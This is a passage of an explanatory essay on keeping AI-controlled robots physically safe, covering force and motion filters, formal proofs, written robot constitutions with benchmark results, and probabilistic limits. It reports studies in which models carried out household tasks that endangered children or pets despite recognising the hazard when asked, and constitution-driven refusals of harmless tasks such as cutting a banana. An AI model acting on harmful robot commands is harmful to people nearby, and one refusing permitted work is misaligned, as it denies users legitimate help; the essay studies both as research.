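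The shield's proof also covers only the initial impact. In these tests, a force sensor on the tool triggered a separate reaction within 100 milliseconds to limit the squeeze that follows.

To test contact in which the person can recoil, the researchers drove the arm into a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of its swing. The calculated energy never exceeded the limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. This evidence is weaker because a pendulum may absorb only part of the robot's energy. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suggest the collisions may have been less elastic than they had assumed.

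The proof depends on several other assumptions. The system must measure the person's position to within a known error, and it needs a complete model of every surface that could trap someone. The proof also assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, although someone snatching at a falling cup might. Thumm and colleagues further assume that people do not move into the robot in a way that makes the collision harder. The shield therefore allows for a person's speed when it calculates where contact could happen, but not when it calculates how hard the contact would be.

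### Permissions that change during a task

Many tasks require a robot to touch one object and avoid an identical one a few centimetres away. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built for one such task, in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in front of a row of electrical switches. The filter checks each command, so it would work the same way if an AI model were sending them.

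In simulation, the robot had to press a guarded button with its right index finger. The filter divided the task into four phases, with different permissions in each:

| Phase | Permitted contact | Limits on motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | None | Stay 30 mm from the cabinet and target button, and 60 mm from other buttons |
| Engage | Pad of the index finger on the target button | At most 25 mm/s in or out and 40 mm/s sideways; press no deeper than 1 mm |
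| Actuate | Same | Same speeds; press no deeper than 25 mm, where the button reaches its stop |
| Retreat | Same, until the finger has separated | No inward motion; at most 60 mm/s outward; sideways speed at most a quarter of outward speed |

The operator requests each phase, but the filter accepts the request only when the finger is in the right place. For example, the finger pad must be within 2 mm of the button and close to its centre before the actuate phase can begin. The button triggers at a depth of 10 mm, so the 1 mm limit in the engage phase prevents an early press. While the finger is on the button, the rest of the right hand must stay at least 5 mm from the button and its guard.

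Liu and colleagues compared four versions. Each made nine runs, one for every combination of three panel positions and three sets of commands: a normal set, one in which a pivoting finger risked touching the guard, and one with added sideways and inward movement.

| Version | Safe completions | Runs with forbidden contact | Unfinished runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 5 of 9 | 4 | 0 |
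| Any part of the robot may touch the target | 6 of 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the finger pad may touch, but no limits on direction | 6 of 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete filter | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

When any part of the robot was allowed to touch the target, the index finger pressed the button correctly, but the middle finger hit the guard with a force of 8 to 9.35 N. Without the limits on direction, the pivoting finger did not complete a press in any of its three runs. In two of them, the filter found no permitted movement and held the arm still. This version made one forbidden contact, during an unfinished run. The nine runs show how each version fails, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail in use.

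The simulated filter also had the exact position of every object. When Liu and colleagues gave the complete version an outdated map, it still pressed a button that had moved 30 mm sideways. After they rotated the panel by 5 degrees, the finger went through every phase without pressing the button. Neither error led to forbidden contact, though they tested only these two errors.

The real robot had a rigid tool on its wrist instead of fingers, so it used a simpler rule. The tool could touch any part of the target switch but had to stay 50 mm from the other switch and the walls. The software worked out their positions from the robot's head camera before each set of trials. None of the switches was live. In each of 12 attempts, the operator tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one. The robot operated the target in 10 attempts and never touched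 the wrong switch. Both failures came when the operator changed the target to a switch that the tool could not properly reach.

This filter addresses the delay between commands that caused the overshoot in the stiffness example. It is meant to refresh the command 50 times a second, and each command may use up at most 35% of the remaining margin. Before sending a command, it calculates the position the arm would reach and, if that position breaks the rule, tries a half, a quarter and an eighth of the movement. Solving the optimisation took about half a millisecond on average.

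Even so, the limit held only for the commanded position, which never came closer than 50 mm to a forbidden object. The joint sensors recorded a minimum of 49.04 mm, probably because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. That difference matters little when the margin is 50 mm, but both figures are distances to boxes that the software had fitted to camera images. If the camera had placed the switch 2 cm from its true position, neither figure would have reflected the error.

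### Safety as a property of the structure

All these filters sit between whatever chooses the actions and the motors that carry them out. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) turns this arrangement into a general principle. The paper concerns software agents, which read files and run commands, but the argument applies equally to robots. Fokou argues that safety instructions and training may improve an AI model's judgement but do not restrict what it can do. If an attacker misleads the model, that same model is still responsible for applying the rules.

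Safety should therefore come from structural properties that "hold regardless of the state of the reasoning component". Reasoning and acting must be handled by separate parts, neither of which can do the other's job, with an independent checker between them that the reasoning part cannot alter. Operating systems already do something similar by keeping ordinary programs away from the core of the computer, however faulty or malicious those programs are.

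Fokou tested the design by assuming that an attacker already controlled the AI and sending 280 harmful actions straight to the checker. With its default settings, the checker blocked 98.9% of them, letting about three through, and raised no false alarms. With its strictest settings, it blocked them all.

The three failures show that structure can ensure every action goes to the checker, but the checker must still recognise the harmful ones. Engineers can likewise arrange a robot's software and wiring so that no command bypasses the filter, but this does not correct a wrong stiffness inside the filter. The design also saves the state of the system before a destructive action so that someone can undo it. Robots lose that protection because nobody can undo an injury such as a crushed finger.

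A check that runs only once, before an action starts, can also miss changes that occur while the robot is moving. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared several designs in 1,000 simulated trials. Their own system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival designs that checked actions in advance, including an imitation of AutoRT's constitution, did equally well. But only their system continued monitoring during the action, and it detected 61.3% of the violations that developed then, while the others detected none. Even then, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of the cases in which conditions drifted. Barrier functions and SARA shield reduce the problem by repeating their checks many times a second, but they can detect changes only in the quantities that their models include.

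### Proofs are about models

The most thorough proofs come from formal verification, in which a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, confirms that a design meets its specification. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for wheeled robots. Their model covers both the controller's separate decisions and the continuous motion between them. For stationary obstacles, they proved that the robot can safely accelerate or choose a new curve if its distance from the nearest one is greater than

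v²/2b + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv)

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its current speed. The second is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates as hard as it can until its next decision and then brakes. At 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a decision every 0.05 seconds, the robot needs about 0.6 m.

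Testing that robot would show only that it stopped in time during the tests. The proof covers every speed, braking power and reaction time, as well as any controller that satisfies the formula, which could include a neural network.

The theorem prover's result still depends on how the researchers define safety. For moving obstacles, they first proved "passive safety", which means the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. A robot can satisfy this and still stop right in front of a cyclist. A stronger version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, given assumptions about their reaction time and brakes.

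A proof also does not guarantee that the rest of the paper is correct. For obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, the proved formula gives a minimum distance of 1.70 m for the robot described above, but the paper's table gives 0.61 m, the same figure as for stationary obstacles. An engineer who relied on the table would leave about a third of the necessary distance.

The main objection to this approach is that a proof applies to a model, which may not match the real world where injuries happen. Mitsch and colleagues accept this, writing that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". In the stiffness example, the hanging bag and the lagging humanoid arm, the world differed from the model. The objection is especially strong for general-purpose robots, because an engineer who does not know what the robot will touch next can hardly know how stiff that object will be.

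Defenders of proofs can reply that every safety method relies on assumptions. A force trip, for example, works correctly only if the installer entered the right tool weight. With a proof, engineers must at least write their assumptions down, so others can examine them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* similarly recommends that safety claims specify the intended users, the task, the environment and the kinds of contact the robot may make.

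The robot can also check some of these assumptions as it works. Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a tool that derives a monitor from the verified model. At each step, the monitor checks whether the model can account for the change between the previous sensor readings and the latest ones. If an obstacle moves faster than the proof assumed, or the controller chooses an acceleration outside the permitted range, the monitor triggers a fallback such as braking. The theorem prover also proves that the monitor matches the model, so nobody has to remember which assumptions to include.

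A monitor relies on sensors, so a biased sensor can hide a broken assumption. It also cannot react until a mismatch appears. In the stiffness example, the model predicts a rise of 10 N and the sensor records 60 N, but by then the force is already 160 N. A cautious first touch would help if the surface were stiff throughout. At 2 mm/s, the arm would advance 0.1 mm between commands, and the force would rise by 6 N instead of the predicted 1 N, so the monitor could stop the arm before it pressed hard. But a hand is soft on the surface and stiff underneath. Its first few millimetres would match the model, and the mismatch would appear only once the arm was pressing against bone. For contacts like that, the engineers have to assume the higher stiffness from the start and accept an arm that moves at 3.3 mm/s.

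## The case for written rules interpreted by an AI model

A barrier function can cap the force on a person's hand because force is a number. But no cap on force or speed stops a robot from leaving a soft toy on a hot stove, an example from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The robot can put the toy there slowly and gently, without touching anyone. The danger comes from what the objects are, and the paper's term for avoiding such dangers is "semantic safety."

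Researchers in Google DeepMind's robotics group, the main developer of robot constitutions, argue that nobody can list every physical danger, let alone express them all as numbers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, from the same group, cites a count of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023. Falls, burns and poisonings are familiar, but many other kinds of accident are too rare for anyone to write a rule about in advance. The group therefore wants a robot to have readable rules and an AI model with enough general knowledge to apply them to whatever its cameras show.

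This was not possible until recently. In 2009, roboticists explained why they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed that obstacle, but if a model already has common sense, why write the rules down?

Sermanet and colleagues answer that models differ in what they have learned, and that the small, fast ones that suit robots may have learned too little about safety. People can also read a constitution, correct it and adapt it to the setting where a robot works. A rule that robots freeze whenever a person is near might suit a factory, but it would make a hospital robot useless. A model that refuses an instruction can also cite the rule behind its refusal.

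Google DeepMind presents this approach as an addition to limits on force and motion. It compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and writes, "No single slice is a perfect barrier."

### How AutoRT checked a task

AutoRT, the data-gathering system with robots in four office buildings, had a short constitution in four categories:

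| Category | Rules, in paraphrase |
| --- | --- |
| Foundational | Do not injure a person. Protect yourself, unless that conflicts with the first rule. Obey people, unless that conflicts with either. |
| Safety | Attempt no task involving people, animals or other living things. Do not handle sharp objects. Do not handle electrical objects. |
| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book. Attempt nothing that needs two arms. |
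| Guidance | Follow the operator's instruction, if there is one. |

The foundational rules adapt Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues dropped his rule against allowing harm through inaction, because their robots could do little to prevent such harm. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for something that would damage the robot. The embodiment rules bar the robot from lifting anything "heavier than a book", which is far vaguer than a limit in kilograms.

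The system chose a task in four steps. First, a vision-language model described the scene and named five objects in it. Second, a language model proposed tasks based on the rules and the description. Third, a language model was given the rules again, along with a list of the ways the robot could carry out a task and some worked examples. It had to assign each proposal to one of those ways or reject it with a reason, such as "violates rule E1, too heavy". Finally, the system picked one of the accepted tasks at random.

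The reviewing model never saw the camera image, so it could not apply the rule about sharp objects to a knife that the first model failed to mention.

To find out how much the rules contributed, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They varied the instructions for proposing tasks and for reviewing them, then counted the tasks that were both safe and feasible:

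| Instructions for proposing tasks | Suitable as proposed | Suitable after review without the rules | Suitable after review with the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately ask for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| With the rules | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

Without the rules, the review achieved almost nothing. With them, it removed 34 of the 36 unsuitable tasks that came from the deliberately unsafe instructions. When the proposals came from a model that had already read the rules, the review removed only 10 of the 15 unsuitable tasks, along with 10 of the 35 suitable ones. The first model had probably filtered out the obvious cases, and a second check against the same rules is likely to repeat some of the first check's mistakes. Two such checks in a row therefore give less protection than one would expect from their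 separate success rates.

### Generating and amending a constitution

AutoRT's designers wrote its rules by hand, so the rules cover only dangers they thought of. Sermanet and colleagues automated the rule-writing. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. An AI model proposed a change to make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it. The model then described several situations that fitted the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones.

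This produces thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it was not already covered and caused no ethical conflict.

The researchers also generated test questions from 338,265 injury reports that US hospital emergency departments filed in 2023. Rules generated only from the pictures still helped with these questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's 89.7% of the time without a constitution and 94.7% of the time with a generated one.

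In a second process, a language model amends the rules. It invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats until it finds no more. For example, Asimov's first law would prevent a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery begins by injuring the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

The amendment makes the law more sensible but less absolute. Under "never injure a person", the robot may not trade an injury against anything else, whereas under "minimise harm" it must weigh one injury against another. A fixed bound on force has no exceptions, so it can be wrong in unusual cases.

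Five rounds of amendment raised one 32-rule constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%, but lengthened it from about 3,000 characters to about 34,000. Amendment can also lower agreement, which fell from 75.1% to 67.7% for Asimov's three laws after ten rounds. The best constitution, with 128 rules and ten rounds of amendment, reached 84.3%. It has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel, so few people would read it before approving it.

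### What 84.3% agreement measures

Each test question gives the model a situation, often with a picture, and an instruction. The model decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. People have separately judged whether the instruction is undesirable. Agreement is the share of questions on which the two judgments match, and random guessing would give about 50%.

The figures from 68.7% to 84.3% are averages of two conditions. In the normal condition, the model just answered the questions. In the adversary condition, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. They did this to test how effective the written rules could be when the model's own values didn't help.

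| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Constitutions helped mostly in the adversary condition. In the normal condition, the best constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and part of that gain may come from the wording, because the model without a constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was desirable. "Do no harm" alone reached 86.3% agreement in the normal condition, which suggests that the agreement came mostly from the model's own judgement. The adversary condition is also milder than a real attack, because a real attacker would be unlikely to tell the model to keep obeying its constitution.

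Even 100% agreement with the human labels would not make a constitution an absolute limit. The labels record what people find undesirable, which includes more than injuries. The score counts a missed danger and a needless refusal as equal errors. It also measures answers to questions, whereas a hard limit restricts the robot's actions.

The best constitution agreed with people 87.7% of the time in the normal condition. At that rate, a robot that judged 50 instructions a day would disagree with people about six times a day if the instructions were as difficult as the test questions. Most household requests are easier. However, these errors differ from the random hardware faults behind the failure rate of a force trip, because if a model misreads a rule, every robot with the same model and rules may make the same mistake.

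Sermanet and colleagues gave examples of such misreadings from live video tests. One model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule required the robot to avoid door handles unless an adult was supervising. The researchers conclude that no perfect constitution exists, and they do not intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees.

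Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a constitution helps a separate model catch dangerous commands. They gave the model camera images and seven commands that attackers in an earlier study had tricked another AI model into issuing to a self-driving robot. Without a constitution, the separate model caught five. Several constitutions raised this to seven, but so did asking the model, without any constitution, to reason step by step and reminding it that the situation was real. The separate check seems to have mattered more than the rules. All seven commands were dangerous, so a model that rejected every command would also have caught them all.

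### Written limits on weight and heat

The first ASIMOV benchmark, by Sermanet and colleagues, mostly tested common sense. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, also tests whether a model can apply a written physical limit. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025, and its results are for models of that time.

In 164 of its tests, the model receives a picture and a limit. For example, each arm can lift 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and anything heavier is forbidden. The model must point to the objects it may handle, and the test counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Other tests concern temperature, the shape of the gripper or the space the robot may move in.

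The best model violated the limit in 38.6% of tests and the worst in 75%, even though the limit was given to them in plain words. Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, so a robot in an ordinary room would probably make fewer errors. The models also had to estimate weight from appearance, while a robot arm can measure the load on its joints as soon as it starts to lift.

The same models did much better with text. Three leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. With video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. The model also has to act in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was within half a second of the human estimate in only 56% of the videos.

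Training reduced violations. The researchers prepared 200 more pictures with limits and wrote out reasoning for each that listed every object and marked it as allowed or forbidden before answering. They trained a Gemini robotics model to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to penalise it for pointing at forbidden objects. The trained model had a lower violation rate than any of the leading models, and its reasoning was half as long as before. This suggests that some of the earlier errors came from careless checking rather than an inability to recognise the objects.

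### Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

In the systems that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, the model that applies the rules also directs the robot's movements. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model, plans a task and calls a separate vision-language-action model (VLA) to carry out the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this arrangement. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses to make unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

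Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other companies' leading models in two safety tests, one of how well a model follows physical constraints and one of how well it detects people. They also found that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

A stop that depends on a model watching video also depends on the model's timing. In a different test, ER 2 had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If it noticed an approaching person equally late, and the person was moving at 1.6 m/s, the speed that SARA shield allows for, they would be about 1.5 metres closer by then.

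In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This warning could cover many of the homes and workplaces where a constitution would be most useful.

Outside the company, *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. The benchmark tests a model's behaviour, but it does not certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers decisions about payload, reach and when to stop. It lists timed faults and sudden disturbances among the things still missing from tests of the ability to make such decisions.

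### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

Most of these benchmarks test a model's answers to questions about a danger. In autumn 2026, two groups of experiments tested whether a model that gives the right answer also acts on that answer when it controls a robot arm.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a low-cost robot arm and gave it three household tasks that would each have put something harmful within reach of a child or a pet. The model never refused, attempting the task in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four, and the other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy.

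Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from those trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, and each time it named the harm and who was at risk. It never declined a harmless instruction.

So the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. While controlling the arm, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps, and each time its next sentence returned to the task. Nearly all the caution it expressed was about its own movements, such as lifting the gripper higher. Grover's explanation is that at each step the model has to give only the next motion towards the user's goal. Its only alternative was to give up, which the instructions reserved for goals that "cannot be achieved". The records fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Grover did not try different instructions. A single sentence reminding the model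 to act safely might have led it to use its knowledge more often.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across seven models. One of its five tasks was openly violent, though the target was a doll. The others seemed mundane but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The models refused 73% of requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by choosing positions for its hand. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

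Errors in recognizing objects explain only part of this. In the simulation, some models received a written list of the objects on the table. For three of the tasks, models that had this list and only had to describe a plan refused 172 of 210 requests. Models that had the same list and controlled the arm never refused.

Sun, Leet and colleagues found four patterns in the records of the real robot. Sometimes the model was unsure what an object was and based its decision on that doubt. More often, it mistook the object for something harmless. In other trials, it identified the object correctly but did not work out what would happen. In a few, it understood both the object and the action and went ahead anyway. A constitution might help with the last two patterns, but it can do little for a model that mistakes a dangerous object for a harmless one.

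The models also seemed to consider harm mainly at the start of a task. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the task had begun, and in 11 of those 12 the evidence was visible in the first image.

### A check before each action

If a model recognises dangers when asked, one remedy is to keep asking it. Asking Grover's question before the robot's first movement would have stopped all 15 harmful instructions, but Grover tested this on recorded images, not on a running robot.

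Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such checks into a working system, *LEASH*. It is a language-conditioned safety filter, meaning that written rules determine what it blocks. At each check, an AI model reads the rules afresh along with the current camera images, whereas other filters of this kind translate the rules into code or formal logic before the robot starts.

It has three checks, or gates. The task gate reviews the instruction before the robot plans anything. The action gate reviews each proposed movement or skill. The commit gate interrupts a long skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, because those steps are hard to undo. At each gate, a model produces a safety score s between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold τ:

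allow if s > τ, otherwise reject

Raising τ should block more unsafe actions but also more harmless ones, the same trade-off as with a force threshold. Only the task gate can end a task. After a rejection by either of the other gates, the planning model has to find another way or stop. The planning model reads the same written policy as the gates.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by running 92 simulated tasks three times each and 13 tasks on a real robot arm once each. Some tasks were harmful from the start, and others became dangerous partway through, for instance when a hand appeared in the container the robot was about to use. The harm rate is the share of runs with actual or potential harm, such as carrying a blade over someone's hand. Safe success means completing a safe task, or refusing or stopping a dangerous one in time.

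| Model and setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, simulated | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, real arm | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
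| GPT-6.1 Sol, real arm | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, real arm | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, real arm | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7, real arm | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Harm fell for every model and safe success rose, so LEASH did not gain its safety by refusing everything. A commercial robot-control service in the same study came close to that, causing no harm but achieving safe success in only 28% of its runs. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, LEASH added about four seconds to an average simulated run of roughly four minutes.

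The zero counts of harm are less conclusive than they look. A robot that caused harm in 20% of runs would still get through 13 independent runs without harm about once in 18 attempts. A robot with a harm rate of about 1% would get through the 276 simulated runs without harm equally often. A 1% rate would be good for an AI model, but it is far higher than the published failure rates of safety hardware.

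LEASH also added the gates and gave the planning model a written policy at the same time. Zhu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately because the extra runs would have cost too much. In their logs, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest themselves. So the written rules seem to have had a large effect, at least on models that follow instructions well. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared not to follow the policy, and some of the harm it still caused came from those runs.

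Some of the harm that remained for the two weakest models came from poor control of movement, not from the meaning of an action. GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with simulated people, and Grok 4.7 struck the table and its own camera. A written policy cannot correct a robot's movements, so these failures support Google DeepMind's view that rules must come on top of low-level limits. The gates also check a long skill only when the robot opens its gripper or pours.

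On the real arm, the four models that caused no harm all had the same 11 safe successes. With a real person in front of the camera, they avoided harm on two tasks, moving a blade around a person's hand and handing a knife to someone, by not completing them. In some of these trials, the robot lifted its arm and then declined, and in others it moved the knife far from the hand and never completed the handover. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined the same tasks.

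## The case for limits stated as probabilities

A robot checks its limits against state estimates, which can be wrong. Large errors are rare, but engineers can seldom give a maximum possible error. Some researchers who study robot control under uncertainty conclude that designers can guarantee only a certain probability that a robot will respect a limit. In their view, even a limit that a manufacturer calls absolute has some chance of failing, so designers should calculate and state that chance.

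Machine-safety engineers already use probabilities to describe component failures when they publish failure rates. Stating limits as probabilities extends this practice to sensors that work as designed but read slightly wrong, and to predictions of what people and objects will do next.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires a robot to respect a limit with at least a stated probability. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, write it with the same function h that control barrier functions use, which is positive inside the safe set:

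P(h(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − β

Here x is the robot's state at the next step and β is the accepted probability of a violation. If β is 0.01, the robot may take only actions that give it at least a 99% chance of being in the safe set one step later.

A robot with a 1% risk limit may not take a risk of 1.1%, however large the gain, whereas a robot that is only penalized for violations might. Any risk below 1% is allowed, though, and a planner that looks for the fastest route will tend to choose one with a risk close to 1%, because a little more risk usually saves a little time.

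To apply the constraint, engineers need to know how often errors of each size occur. They can assume a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but if extreme errors are more common than the curve predicts, the robot will break the limit more often than promised. Conformal prediction does not require this assumption.

### Conformal prediction with 19 errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend it for robots partly because it works with any estimator, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

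Suppose an arm must never press with more than 50 N. Engineers press it against an accurate scale 19 times, in the positions and at the speeds it will use at work. Each time, they subtract the arm's own estimate from the scale's reading, so a positive error means that the arm pressed harder than it estimated. In order of size, the errors in newtons are:

−1.8, −1.5, −1.1, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1, 2.9

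If the arm's 20th press is of the same kind as the first 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the largest, above 2.9 N, is therefore 1 in 20. So with 95% probability, the true force is no more than the estimate plus 2.9 N. If the engineers set the threshold at 50 − 2.9 = 47.1 N, the check will miss a force above 50 N in at most 5% of presses.

In general, the engineers sort K errors and take the one in place

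p = (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the accepted probability of a larger error. For 90%, p is 18. The 18th error is 2.1 N, so the threshold can rise to 47.9 N. For 99%, p is 20, but there are only 19 errors. The method then returns an infinite margin, which means that 19 presses cannot support a 99% promise at any threshold.

A finite margin requires collecting at least (1 − δ)/δ errors, where δ is the allowed violation rate. That is 99 errors for a 99% guarantee and 999,999 for a violation rate of one in a million. At one press a minute, day and night, collecting a million errors would take almost two years.

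The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 19 errors the engineers might have collected. A set that happens to contain no large errors gives too small a margin. Lindemann and colleagues give a formula by which about one set in seven would produce a margin that holds less than 90% of the time. With 1,000 errors, the true figure would nearly always be between 93% and 97%.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach two places it could locate only with noisy sensors. The robot aimed for a tighter tolerance than the task required, and the difference was the conformal margin. They repeated the sensor calibration 500 times for each of three data set sizes. The sensor error stayed within the margin in 94.7% to 96.3% of repetitions, against a target of 95%.

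### A walking robot among chairs

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tried conformal prediction on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. The robot had to cross an 8-by-8-metre room containing four to eight chairs. A neural network drew a box around each chair it detected, and the robot planned a path between the boxes. The network could draw a box too small or in the wrong place, so a path that looked clear might run into a chair.

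The researchers calibrated the network in 400 simulated rooms. For each room, they calculated how much they had to enlarge the boxes to cover every chair completely from every sampled viewpoint. They counted this worst case as the room's single error.

They used the worst case because the margin changes where the robot goes. With larger boxes, the robot takes different routes and sees the chairs from new angles, so errors recorded along the old routes would no longer be representative.

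The target was safety in at least 85% of new rooms, and the calculated margin was 0.73 m on every side of each box. Margins that large could close most of the gaps in a crowded room. To regain space, the robot combined views, treating a spot as occupied only if it lay inside the enlarged boxes from every view so far.

In 30 chair layouts, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. The researchers calibrated a second version on errors averaged over viewpoints, which gave a margin of only 0.02 m. That version mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Both versions used conformal prediction, so the difference came from how the researchers defined a single error.

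Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% figure. A robot that failed in 20% of rooms would still do this well in about one of every eight sets of thirty trials. The chairs also stood still, and Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people to future work. Few people would accept a 15% chance of a collision with a person, and making that chance much smaller would require more calibration rooms and probably larger boxes.

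### Conditions that differ from the calibration data

Conformal prediction works only if new situations resemble the ones in the calibration data. Formally, the old and new errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Suppose the force estimate in the earlier example drifts after calibration and now reads 2 N lower than before. Every error grows by 2 N, so 5 of the 19 would exceed the 2.9 N margin. The margin would then fail in roughly a quarter of presses instead of one in 20, and the robot could not detect this from its own estimates.

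A promise can also hold on average and fail where it matters most. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, simulated a vehicle on four maps with both normal and slippery ground. They predicted a range for its next position and velocity, with a target of 90%, and measured how often the range contained the true values:

| Ground | One margin for the whole map | Margin adapted to local conditions |
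| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100% | 90.5–91.2% |
| Slippery | 61.8–71.6% | 91.0–93.8% |

The single margin was too small on slippery ground and far too large elsewhere. On normal ground, the range had 40 to 53 times the volume it needed, so a vehicle using it would keep away from obstacles it could pass safely.

The adapted margin comes from a method called OCULAR. It uses the vehicle's velocity, its intended acceleration and an image of the ground ahead to sort the calibration data into groups with errors of similar size, and gives each group its own margin. In each test, the calibration data came only from the other three maps, so the vehicle did not have to drive across a new area first to find out where it was slippery.

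The robot must still have driven on slippery ground somewhere. The guarantee also covers only one step ahead and applies to each group of situations as a whole. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual situation from a finite amount of data, unless the range it predicts includes every possible outcome.

Lindemann and colleagues describe other remedies. If engineers can bound how much the new conditions differ from the old, they can widen the margin to match, although a large difference may make it infinite. If only the mix of conditions has changed, for example because wet floors have become more common, they can give errors from wet floors more weight, but they have to know how much more common wet floors are.

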